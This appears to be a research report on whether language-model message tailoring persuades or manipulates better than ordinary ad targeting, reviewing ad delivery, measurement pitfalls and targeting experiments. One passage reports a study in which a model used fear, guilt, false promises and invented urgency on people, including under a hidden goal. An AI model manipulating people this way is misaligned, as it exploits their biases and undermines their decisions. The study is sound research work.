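# Does tailoring by language models add manipulative power beyond existing ad targeting?

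## What ad targeting does, what language models change, and how uplift is measured

Online advertising appeals to businesses and political campaigns largely because they can choose who sees an ad. They choose by age, sex and location, by what people have clicked on or bought, and sometimes by guesses about personality. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text to write messages and hold conversations, now make it cheap to write a different message for every recipient. Researchers disagree about whether this gives advertisers and campaigns more influence than the older methods did. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what studies compare and measure.

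### How an online ad reaches a person

An advertiser on Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, chooses an objective (such as website visits or app downloads), an audience and the content of the ad. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that each time an ad slot comes up in someone's feed, Meta holds an auction among the ads whose chosen audience includes that person. Meta multiplies each bid by the "estimated action rate", the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants, and then takes the quality of the ad into account. It shows the ad with the greatest total value, even if another advertiser bid more.

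Suppose one shop bids $10 for a purchase and Meta's models predict a 1 per cent chance of one, while another shop bids $4 and the predicted chance is 5 per cent. Leaving quality aside, showing the first shop's ad is worth 10 cents and showing the second's is worth 20 cents, so the lower bid wins. An ad that suits its viewer is therefore cheaper to show. Instagram tells its users that the models may use their activity both on and off Meta's services to predict how likely they are to act. Search advertising works similarly, except that the user has typed in what they want. Google's *The ad auction* describes matching ads to the search phrase, removing the ineligible ones and ranking the rest by a score that combines bid, quality and the context of the search.

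Meta (2024) described a "retrieval" stage that cuts tens of millions of candidate ads to a few thousand before larger models rank them. *GRACE* (2026) describes the conventional sequence, in which the advertiser's audience rules come first and only filter the ads, and retrieval and ranking then select from those that remain.

An advertiser's budget rarely covers everyone in the chosen audience, so the platform picks who within it will see the ad, favouring the people it expects to respond. This is called delivery optimization. It also affects political ads. According to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024), Facebook may charge two campaigns very different prices for the same audience at the same time, depending on how well its algorithm estimates that each politician's leanings fit that audience.

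In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on Facebook ads to test how much an ad's audience could vary when the targeting stayed the same. With identical targeting, ads about bodybuilding could reach an audience more than 80 per cent male, and ads about cosmetics could reach one more than 90 per cent female. The researchers then made the images over 98 per cent transparent, so that a person would see only a white square. Facebook still delivered the stereotypically male and female versions to different audiences, which suggests that software was classifying the images, since users had nothing to react to.

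Advertisers have since left more of the choice of audience to the platforms. According to *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Advantage+ system treats the attributes an advertiser enters as suggestions, and may show the ad to people outside the stated audience if it predicts they will engage. These predictions are also improving. Meta's *From user sequences to scaling laws* (2026) describes models that process thousands of a user's past clicks, views and purchases. Meta credits these models, together with other modelling changes, with a 6 per cent rise in conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) on Instagram and 3 per cent on Facebook. The models are built on the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but they rank ads and don't write text. An ordinary campaign in 2026 already runs on large AI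 models, and the "existing ad targeting" that language models are compared with keeps changing.

### Targeting and tailoring

Targeting means choosing which people see which message. Tailoring, which many papers call personalization, means changing the content of a message to suit its recipient. Microtargeting can refer to either when it is based on several personal attributes and aimed at small groups or individuals. Psychological targeting combines the two by matching messages to traits such as extraversion, which advertisers often infer from online behaviour. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica notoriously said it could do this.

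A language model tailors the wording of an ad, but the advertiser and the platform still decide who sees it. The European Union's regulation on political advertising already divides the platform's part in that decision into "targeting techniques" and "ad-delivery techniques".

In practice, targeting and tailoring overlap. Advertisers can tailor ads crudely without a language model. *Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a feature that lets them attach an age range and gender to each image or video in a campaign, so that women see the women's sweaters. Tailored text can also change who sees an ad, because delivery depends on content. El Fraihi and colleagues found that wording aimed at women shifted delivery towards women even when no targeting was set. A live campaign with tailored ads may therefore do better because the words suited the readers or because the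 platform showed the ads to different people.

Targeting pays off when some people are likelier than others to respond. Tailoring needs something more specific, namely that different people respond best to different messages. Write *e(m, p)* for the change that message *m* produces in person *p*. Then:

- the best generic message achieves the maximum, over all messages *m*, of the average of *e(m, p)* across people;
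- perfect tailoring achieves the average, across people, of the maximum of *e(m, p)* over all messages.

Perfect tailoring can never do worse than the best generic message, but it adds nothing if the same message works best on everybody, however much data the advertiser has. In practice, advertisers have to guess which message suits each person, and tailoring based on bad guesses can do worse than a generic message.

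### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind, provides the usual definitions in this field. It uses "persuasion" as the umbrella term for influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion works by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. AI output is manipulative if it meets three conditions: it is likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do; it works by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information; and it is likely to degrade the autonomy, quality or integrity of their decision-making.

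El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line is hard to draw in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. They see "little inherent process harm" in tailoring, meaning that fitting a message to someone does not by itself damage that person's reasoning. Giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break, for instance, is ordinary good advice. But tailoring can make a manipulative tactic work better, as when fearmongering is aimed at a person prone to anxiety.

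Most experiments measure persuasion, not manipulation. They record whether people changed their minds, but a survey scale can't distinguish a change caused by a sound argument from one caused by a scare. This problem affects even studies designed to examine manipulation. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk with a Google model about public policy, finance or health, or read static cards. They named their main outcome "persuasive efficacy" because either honest or manipulative content could have caused the changes they recorded.

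To measure manipulation, they had to count the tactics separately, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and invented urgency. In the policy conversations, the model used these tactics in 30.3 per cent of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a hidden goal. But on those topics, at least, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act. A large persuasive effect is therefore poor evidence that a message manipulated anyone.

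### What an AI campaign changes

A campaign that uses a language model may differ from an ordinary one in four respects:

- better generic writing, if the model produces a stronger message for everybody;
- tailoring, if it fits the message to the recipient;
- conversation, if it answers questions and objections where an ad would deliver a fixed text;
- lower cost or greater volume, if the campaign can afford more messages or reach more people.

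A study can measure uplift from tailoring only if it tests tailored messages. Studies of "AI persuasion" usually don't, though people often read their results as being about personalized persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found just one study in its review that explicitly implemented personalization, and most of the others tested one-size-fits-all messages.

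Researchers can measure how much each feature of a persuasive message contributes to its effect by assigning the features at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) did this for political issues, randomizing whether a participant had a conversation or read a static message, which model produced it, which of eight rhetorical strategies the model used, and whether the model received the participant's personal data. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that in large experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, conversation moved attitudes 41 to 52 per cent further than a single static message did.

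Conversation and tailoring overlap, however. A chatbot that starts out knowing nothing about a person still learns what they object to and responds to it, and El-Sayed and colleagues count this real-time adjustment among the things that make AI persuasion a new kind of risk. When an experiment compares chatbots with and without personal data, both adapt during the conversation, so the difference in their persuasiveness measures only the effect of the data. Adapting to the person in general could have a larger effect, part of which is counted in the effect of conversation.

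Cost and volume change how many readers an advertiser can reach, or how many versions it can try, but not the effect on each reader. By late 2024, according to Meta, more than a million advertisers were already using its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) describes a later product in which the advertiser provides context and guidance and the platform does the rest.

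### What the message is compared with

Uplift is the extra effect of a new method over a stated alternative, so its size depends heavily on which alternative a study picks. In an invented example, a campaign measures agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, and people average 56 after reading a message that a language model has tailored to them.

| What the comparison group reads | Its average agreement | Apparent effect of the tailored message |
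|---|---|---|
| No message | 50 | +6 |
| A mismatched message, tailored to traits the reader lacks | 52 | +4 |
| A generic message from a human writer | 53 | +3 |
| A generic message from the same model | 55 | +1 |
| The best targeted ad the campaign already has | 56 | 0 |

The tailored message is the same in every row. It looks effective when compared with no message, but it has no advantage over the ad the campaign would have run anyway. Someone could truthfully report any of the five numbers as the effect of AI personalization.

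Comparing the tailored message with no message shows that it works, but the 6-point difference includes the effect of everything about it. Comparing it with the human-written generic message gives a 3-point difference that combines two of the four parts, with 2 points coming from the model's better writing and 1 from tailoring. Only comparing it with a generic message from the same model isolates the effect of tailoring.

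Using a mismatched message as the control can overstate the benefit of tailoring. Both groups read something tailored, so only the fit differs, but a bad fit can make a message less persuasive than a generic one. In the example, 1 of the 4 points comes from the good fit helping and the other 3 from the bad fit hurting. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern with real appeals for charitable donations. Falsely personalized appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while properly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one. Without the generic condition, personalization would have appeared to work in both.

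Comparing the model's tailored ads with the campaign's best existing ad is most useful to someone deciding whether to switch. It also comes closest to measuring what risk assessors call marginal risk, the risk a technology adds to what is already possible without it. But the comparison does little to explain its result. Finding no difference could mean that tailoring does nothing, or that it helps but the campaign's copywriters are better than the model.

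Measured uplift depends on what the comparison group saw and how its members were selected. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the control group read static cards that leaned to one side of the issue, as the chatbot did. The results therefore measure the chatbot's added effect over a slanted text, and its effect over no message could well be bigger. Tests on live ad platforms have a different weakness. Meta's A/B tool assigns each version of an ad a separate slice of the audience, but the delivery system still chooses the people within each slice who are most likely to respond, as El Fraihi and colleagues point out. The groups who see the two versions are therefore no longer comparable, and any difference in response reflects both the wording and the delivery.

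### What the studies measure

Some studies measure perceived persuasiveness by asking people how convincing or appealing a message is, which is easy to do. Others measure attitudes before and after the message, or compare them with a control group's, and a few record behaviour such as donations. These measures can give different results. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as distinct outcomes, cites experiments in which changes to a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy but did not consistently change whether they gave to charity. People may also rate a tailored message highly because they notice that it is about them. Higher ratings for tailored messages are therefore weak evidence that they persuade more.

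A "percentage point" can mean one point on a 0 to 100 attitude scale or one per cent of people changing their answer, which are different quantities. An average shift of 6 points on the scale might mean that everybody moved slightly, or that 12 per cent of people moved 50 points and the rest did not move.

Other studies report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 6-point shift is 0.24 standard deviations. In a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same shift is 0.4. Odds ratios, which Akbulut and colleagues use, can mislead a casual reader more. If the share of people signing a petition rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the odds increase by half, and a rise from 2 to 3 per cent increases them by about the same proportion.

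The spread also determines how large a study has to be. With a standard deviation of 25 points, a conventional 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, an experiment needs about 270 people per group to detect the 6-point difference from no message. It needs about 9,800 per group to detect the 1-point difference from a good generic message. Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces that to roughly 3,500 if the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. So a finding of "no significant benefit" from tailoring in a study with a few hundred participants does not show that the benefit is zero.

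Finally, nearly all the experiments that measure attitudes rely on forced exposure, in which paid participants must read, watch or converse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) told its participants to read the argument carefully for at least 45 seconds. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five rounds of chat. People scrolling past an ad don't have to engage with it, and Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

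In the invented example, if only one in twenty recipients reads the tailored message, its 6-point effect shrinks to an average of 0.3 points across all recipients. At the same reading rate, the generic message from the same model has an average effect of 0.25 points, so tailoring adds only 0.05 points.

Experiments that require everyone to read a message can also hide an advantage of tailoring. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research on nutrition advice suggesting that people give more attention to a message that seems personally relevant. If tailoring doubled the share of people who read the message, its average effect would be 0.6 points, more than twice that of the generic version. An experiment that pays everyone to read would miss most of that gain.

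## Survey experiments on targeting before language models

In a survey experiment on advertising, researchers recruit people online, show each of them a randomly chosen ad or no ad, and then ask what they think of the policy or candidate. These studies rely on forced exposure, but delivery optimization can't distort the comparison because the researchers decide who sees each ad. Before language models could write the messages, researchers used such experiments to test whether showing different people different ads from a fixed stock works better than showing everyone the best one.

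### When targeting pays

The gain from perfect targeting has the same form as the gain from perfect tailoring, except that the campaign chooses among ads it already has. With *e(m, p)* again as the effect of message *m* on person *p*, it is:

gain = (average over people of the maximum of *e(m, p)* over messages) − (maximum over messages of the average of *e(m, p)* over people)

Take two groups of equal size and two ads, with effects in points on an attitude scale:

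| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees ad A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone sees ad B | 3 | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Each group sees its best ad | 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 |

A campaign that can run only one ad should run B, which has an average effect of 3.25 points. Showing A to group 1 and B to group 2 raises the average to 3.75. The gain is 0.5 points, or 15 per cent, and all of it comes from group 1, because group 2 sees B either way.

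Matching helps only because a different ad works best in each group. If B moved group 1 by 3 points and group 2 by 1 point, group 1 would still respond much more, but A would be the best ad for both groups and matching would add nothing.

Responses to the same ad can differ between groups. *Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (2021) reanalyses an experiment in which targeted ads raised Republicans' belief in climate change by 7 percentage points on average, and other people's by less. The researchers trained a model to predict the effect on each person and checked its predictions on separate test samples. They found that the same campaign could considerably strengthen or weaken belief, depending on who saw it. The best predictors were party, ethnicity and age. A campaign could use such predictions to avoid people who would react badly,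 but to gain from matching ads to people, it would also need a second ad that worked on them.

The campaign must also know which group each person belongs to. In the worked example, targeting beats showing B to everyone only if the campaign places more than 60 per cent of people correctly. At 80 per cent, it gets half the gain it would get from placing everyone correctly. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found a similar obstacle in commercial marketing. Most of the variation in how well campaigns worked came from differences between customers, but a broad set of behavioural data didn't explain most of those differences, so advertisers couldn't use them for targeting.

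### Why noisy results exaggerate the gain

A real campaign can only estimate these effects, and the highest estimate tends to be inflated by chance. Suppose a campaign tests 26 ads on ten equal groups. Every ad actually moves everyone by 3 points, so the true gain from targeting is zero, but each estimate for one ad in one group has a standard error (a typical chance error) of 1 point.

The highest of 26 such estimates will be about 2 points too high on average, so the highest-scoring ad in each group will seem to move people by about 5 points. The estimates for the whole audience combine all ten groups and vary less, so the highest of those will be only about 0.6 points too high. The campaign would conclude that targeting adds about 1.4 points. Dividing the audience into more groups increases the error, because each estimate is based on fewer people.

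Researchers can avoid this by choosing the ads using one set of participants and measuring the ads' effects on another. The second set's answers played no part in the choice, so luck in the first set's answers doesn't inflate the measured effects. In the example, the targeted ads and the single best ad would both have measured effects of about 3 points.

### The gain over the best single ad

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. MIT News reports in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* that they ran the experiments in 2022 on two policies: the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, a proposed immigration law, and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. In the first phase, over 23,000 people either read basic information about a policy or watched one of many video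 ads about it. According to Druckman's *Persuasive Political Targeting* (2023), there were 26 messages, with appeals ranging from values to expert opinion. The team then used a machine learning model to estimate which message worked best on people with different characteristics, such as age, gender, party and moral values.

In the second phase, the researchers assigned over 5,000 other people to one of four conditions. The control group again read basic information. A second group saw an ad picked at random, a third saw the ad that had performed best overall in the first phase, and a fourth saw the ad the model picked for them. The model used between one and four personal characteristics, so the researchers could also test whether more data helped.

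Averaged over the two policies, the matched ads were about 70 per cent more persuasive than the best single ad and, according to Druckman, about 200 per cent more persuasive than a random ad. So if a random ad moved people by 1 point, the best single ad would move them by about 1.8 and a matched ad by 3. Nearly two fifths of the matched ads' advantage over a random ad came from testing alone, with no data about the recipient.

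A 70 per cent gain is large, because with two equal groups and ads that never backfire, targeting can at most double the effect of the best single ad. Doubling requires each ad to work on one group and have no effect on the other. The gain would be 70 per cent, for example, if each ad moved its target group by 4 points and the other group by only 0.7.

The figure is also uncertain. If the sample was split evenly, with about 1,250 people in each condition, and answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two groups would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, before any adjustment for people's earlier views. MIT News reports that the gain varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller still in a second experiment, which simulated a less common kind of campaign. In that experiment, the ads covered several issues instead of one, and Druckman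 reports that microtargeting did no better than the best single message.

Targeting by several characteristics worked no better than targeting by one, such as party. Perhaps responses to policy ads differ mainly along party lines. Or perhaps the first phase was too small to detect finer differences. It spread 23,000 people over 26 messages, which is fewer than 900 per message, and four characteristics with three levels each would divide those into 81 profiles of about 11 people. Machine learning can share information between profiles, but it can't make up for so little data. In either case, a campaign that tests on this scale gains little from detailed personal data.

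Targeting may work better for product ads than for political ads. David Rand, who coauthored the study, points out that Facebook can learn whether someone bought the item and keep adjusting its targeting, whereas political campaigns rarely find out whether an ad changed anyone's mind.

### A simulated campaign against Biden

Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* (2021) tested Trump campaign ads against Joe Biden six days before the 2020 US presidential election. On 28 October, 1,416 people each watched one of five ads, picked at random. The ads' topics included gun rights, neglected veterans and the alleged corruption of Biden's son. Jacobs-Harukawa then trained a model on these people's responses and on traits such as age, race, income and party. The next 845 people each saw the ad that the model predicted would most damage their opinion of Biden.

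Among the 586 people who supported neither party and had not yet voted, the matched ads raised the share who disliked Biden by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share who intended to vote for him by 7.1 points, compared with a random ad. The matched ads had no significant effect on Democrats, Republicans or the sample as a whole.

These effects are large for political advertising, and there are several reasons to doubt their size. They are the only two significant results out of nine (three outcomes in each of three political groups), and small samples tend to produce significant results only when they overestimate an effect. The result for voting intention was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level under a different statistical model. Assignment also wasn't random, because the first participants to arrive became the comparison group and later ones saw the matched ads. This may matter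 little, since the changeover took less than an hour and Jacobs-Harukawa checked for systematic differences between the groups and found none.

The choice of a random ad as the comparison matters more, because a competent campaign would test its ads and run the best one. The best single ad is a harder benchmark, and GPT-4's microtargeted messages later failed to beat it in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Jacobs-Harukawa attributes 98 per cent of the effect to better matching and only 2 per cent to showing the stronger ads more often, which suggests that a single best ad would not have achieved much. But the choice of ads made that result likely, because the five ads had to address clearly different audiences, with none likely to outperform the rest (Jacobs-Harukawa 2021, supplement). The experiment therefore shows what targeting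 might do with ads that suit it unusually well.

Jacobs-Harukawa also calculates that a 7.1-point drop could have flipped Arizona, where 35.1 per cent of voters are registered as unaligned and Biden won by 0.3 per cent. If every unaligned voter watched, the drop would equal about 2.5 per cent of the electorate, so to cover the margin, roughly one in eight of them would have to watch and the effect would have to last until they voted.

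### Finding a better ad for everyone

The largest body of evidence on ordinary campaign ads comes from campaigns' own tests. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning organisations ran in 2018 and 2020 through the ad-testing company Swayable. The experiments covered 617 ads and over 500,000 respondents. Hewitt and colleagues had the complete archive, so neither campaigns nor journals could keep disappointing results out of the analysis.

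The average ad changed vote choice by between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points. The researchers also estimated how much the ads' true effects varied, after removing chance error. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows the expected effect of the best of five ads, assuming that true effects follow a bell curve and that testing always identifies the best one.

| Elections | Average effect of an ad | Standard deviation of true effects | Best of five ads |
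|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

The best of five ads would therefore be roughly 45 to 75 per cent more persuasive than one picked at random, and the campaign could choose it without knowing anything about individual viewers. Real tests are noisy, so the actual improvement would be smaller. Even so, simulations by Hewitt and colleagues suggest that campaigns should spend over 10 per cent of their media budgets on testing.

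Testing ads is valuable partly because nobody can reliably predict which will work best. The researchers coded the ads for features that academics and consultants believe to be persuasive, including negative tone, new facts, emotional appeals and testimonials. These features explained very little of the variation in the ads' effects, and those associated with stronger effects in the 2018 races were not in 2020. This is a problem for tailoring too, because experts who can't tell which ad will work on voters in general may not do much better at guessing which will work on a 40-year-old independent.

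Average effects don't show whether different ads suit different voters. To examine that question, Tappin, who worked on both this project and the microtargeting study, has since pooled hundreds of tests of real campaign ads in a meta-analysis. His talk *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting* (2024) describes using differences in the ads' effects between subgroups to simulate a targeted campaign. The simulation suggests that targeting adds little, and perhaps a negligible amount given how campaigns currently work.

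That is hard to reconcile with the 70 per cent gain in the earlier experiment, unless the available ads explain the difference. The earlier experiment offered a wide range of arguments for a single policy, and Jacobs-Harukawa chose ads that had contrasting audiences. Campaigns that make most of their ads for the same broad set of persuadable voters would have much less variety to draw on when matching ads to people.

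### Matching messages to motives

Psychologists usually start with a recipient's trait or goal and write a message to fit it, which is tailoring as well as targeting. To recruit volunteers, for example, they might stress networking if the recipient wants relationships, or the benefits to society if the recipient has altruistic goals. The Facebook trials of personality-matched ads apply the same idea.

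Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), in *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, pooled 702 experiments, with 206,482 participants, on matching messages to people's goals, needs and values. Matched messages were more persuasive than comparison messages, with an average correlation of *r* = 0.20 between receiving a matched message and the outcome (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). Earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of matching, mostly to demographics or specific beliefs, usually found correlations below 0.10.

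With two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.20 is a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, or 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. The average 2018 ad in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by 2.3 points, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Taken at face value, the effect that matching adds is more than eight times the full effect of an average campaign ad.

Part of the gap probably comes from the subject matter. The matching experiments include messages about consumer products and health, on which people may have no firm opinion, while most voters in a national election already know which side they prefer. The use of mismatched comparison messages probably explains some of the gap too, since the pooled effect was largest when the comparison message conflicted with people's motives.

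Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, distinguish messages that conflict with a person's motives from those that merely don't engage them. In their first experiment, 689 Americans read appeals for an invented volunteer organisation. Appeals that conflicted with readers' reasons for volunteering did worse than neutral ones, especially when those reasons were important to the readers. In the second, with 1,101 people, showing liberals an appeal to conservative values, or conservatives an appeal to liberal values, did more harm than a well-matched appeal did good. The researchers conclude that sending everybody the same neutral message, which is also cheaper, may sometimes be the better choice.

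Studies of political messages show the same risk. Druckman describes an experiment by Hersh and Schaffner in which appeals to groups such as Latinos or born-again Christians hardly persuaded members of those groups but put off other people who saw them. Flores and Coppock found that Spanish-language ads won support among bilingual voters and lost it among those who spoke only English. Matching messages to values has also had mixed results. Feinberg and Willer made conservatives more favourable to environmental laws by appealing to purity, while Severson and Coleman had no success with religious or economic arguments for climate policy.

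Researchers in many matching experiments also have an advantage over advertisers, who usually have to infer people's motives from data. Effects were larger when researchers created the motive than when they measured an existing one. Bayes and colleagues, for instance, prompted Republicans to care about accuracy, party loyalty or moral values, and then showed them a climate message to match.

Publication bias may inflate the average further, because journals are more likely to publish experiments in which matching worked. The 2022 meta-analysis includes funnel plots, which show whether small studies report suspiciously large effects, and other sensitivity tests. These checks are less reliable when true effects vary as much as they do here, since small studies may differ from large ones for reasons other than publication bias. The Swayable archive avoids this problem because it contains every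 test.

Even with a sound average, an advertiser wouldn't know what to expect next time. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or to stress gains over losses. For a typical choice, the average difference in persuasiveness was an *r* of about 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges in which a new study's result should fall. These included both positive and negative values, so the option that is better on average could easily be worse in a particular case. Specifying when an option should work better didn't solve this.

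The Swayable archive is the better guide to what a political ad can do, because it has complete results for real ads tested during real campaigns. The 70 per cent gain is a reasonable upper figure for what matching might add. That gain, applied to the best of five ads in the table, would come to 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race and 2.8 points in the 2018 contests, and only among people who watched. Tappin's simulation suggests a much smaller gain. The matching experiments give more reason to expect a benefit where people have not yet formed an opinion, as with an unfamiliar product or charity.

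## Field studies of existing ad targeting

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on American campaigns, did much to popularize the idea that personal data gives advertisers unusual power over voters. Its parent company, SCL, advertised that it had "Over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), opened an investigation in 2017 and sent Parliament its final account in October 2020, after reviewing 700 terabytes of data and over 300,000 documents.

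The ICO thought the advertised figure may have been exaggerated. That figure implies 1.15 trillion data points, while the datasets the ICO found evidence of total about 400 billion, although its list is incomplete. Most of this was ordinary commercial data. Voter files held about 50 data points on each of 160 million people, and consumer files held another 500 on each of a similar number and 3,000 on each of 100 million. The psychological profiles held only ten data points on each of 30 million people.

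Those profiles came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. About 300,000 Facebook users installed his app, which included a personality quiz and collected data about their friends. Facebook estimated that the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan used the quiz scores and the pages people had "liked" to predict the personalities of friends who had not taken the quiz. His company then matched the predictions to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. SCL ran further models on the matched records to score people for partisanship and other attributes, and to group similar people who might receive the same ads.

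The ICO found that SCL mostly used free, well-known machine learning software and standard procedures, and that nothing in its methods was proprietary. The models had some success in predicting the attributes of people in their training data, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. In internal messages, some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company's leaders were telling the public.

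The ICO investigated how data was handled and did not try to measure whether any ad changed a vote. It could not establish which of Kogan's data, if any, went into a particular campaign. The scandal is good evidence that a company obtained and used personal data improperly, but it does not show what ads based on personality can do.

### Ads matched to personality

In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) report on three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people who had liked a given page. The researchers had a database of millions of users' Likes and their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire. They calculated the average personality scores of the people who liked each page, then targeted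 the pages with the most extreme averages. For example, they treated people who liked "Stargate" or "Computers" as introverts and people who liked "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women for a week, using some ads written for introverts and others for extraverts. Introverted and extraverted audiences each saw both kinds. The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience, a trait that involves curiosity and a preference for novelty. The table shows how many people bought something or installed the app for every 100,000 reached, calculated from the researchers' counts.

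| Audience | Matched ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer: introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer: extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app: low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app: high openness | 478 | 537 |

In the beauty campaign, people who saw a matched ad were 54 per cent more likely to buy than people who saw a mismatched one. The rate rose from about 10 purchases per 100,000 people to 15, or one extra purchase for every 19,000 people reached. The whole campaign produced 390 purchases. In the crossword campaign, matching raised installs by 31 per cent, from about 5 per 1,000 people to 6.6.

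Both percentages compare matched ads with mismatched ads, which an advertiser would have no reason to run. Matching can also be compared with the best single set of ads, using the figures in the table. If the retailer had shown the introvert ads to equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, it would have made 13.6 sales per 100,000 people. Matching would have made 15.1, a gain of 11 per cent. That gain depends entirely on extraverts responding better to the extravert ads than to the introvert ads, and the difference (117 purchases against 90) could be due to chance.

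For the crossword app, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have worked slightly better than matching. These comparisons are slightly biased against matching, because they pick the best single option after seeing the results. Even so, most of the advantage that Matz and colleagues reported came from avoiding bad matches.

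The third campaign did use an ordinary ad as the comparison. A games company was already advertising a bubble-shooting game to people who had liked similar games, and the researchers found that this audience was unusually introverted. They replaced the company's "Ready? FIRE!" message with one that began "Phew! Hard day?" and offered a puzzle to wind down with. The new message raised installs from 3.2 to 3.7 per 1,000 people. The test included only this audience, so the calmer message may have been a better ad for people in general, not just introverts. Matz and colleagues cite additional analyses suggesting that general appeal doesn't explain the whole difference.

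The researchers call their results conservative because they inferred each person's personality from a single Like, and a full history of online behaviour would reveal more. But they also chose Likes from the extremes of each trait, where matching should matter most. Most customers are closer to the middle, and the researchers left open whether matching works as well for them.

### The dispute over delivery

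Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook's delivery optimization could have produced the differences, because Facebook chose which members of each audience saw the ads.

This kind of bias would create a false matching effect only if Facebook found better customers specifically when ad and audience matched. That could happen if, say, an extravert ad attracted a few early responses from very sociable women and the system then showed it to more people like them. If Facebook instead found better customers for one ad regardless of audience, or within one audience regardless of ad, the bias would largely cancel out when the researchers compared matched with mismatched pairs.

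In their *Reply to Eckles et al.*, Matz and colleagues accepted that such algorithms can threaten field studies in general, but argued that they were unlikely to explain this pattern of results. The beauty campaign leaves the question open, because matched and mismatched ads attracted clicks at the same rate and differed only in purchases. Either the matched ads made people more willing to buy once they reached the shop, or they drew clicks from people who were already more likely to buy. Facebook's choice of who saw each ad could have contributed to the second effect.

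Later work on ad platforms supports the objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) describes a study that used simulations, statistical analysis and a real A/B test to show that platforms deliver competing ads to different mixes of people. It advises that advertisers can keep using A/B tests to predict which ad will do best on the same platform with the same settings, but should not treat the results as the effect of the ad itself.

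Matz and colleagues' finding therefore still supports a commercial claim, that an advertiser who wrote ads for introverts and extraverts and ran them on Facebook in the same way might well sell more than one who mismatched them. The trials are much weaker evidence that matching wording to someone's personality changes what that person wants. They also advertised cheap consumer products, which a small nudge may be enough to sell, and did not test political ads.

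### Persuasion in real elections

Political scientists can avoid the delivery problem by randomizing voters from a list before a campaign contacts anyone, then surveying them or checking voting records. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. In the existing studies, contact within two months of a general election changed vote choice by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55), or about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman conclude that the best estimate of the effect is zero.

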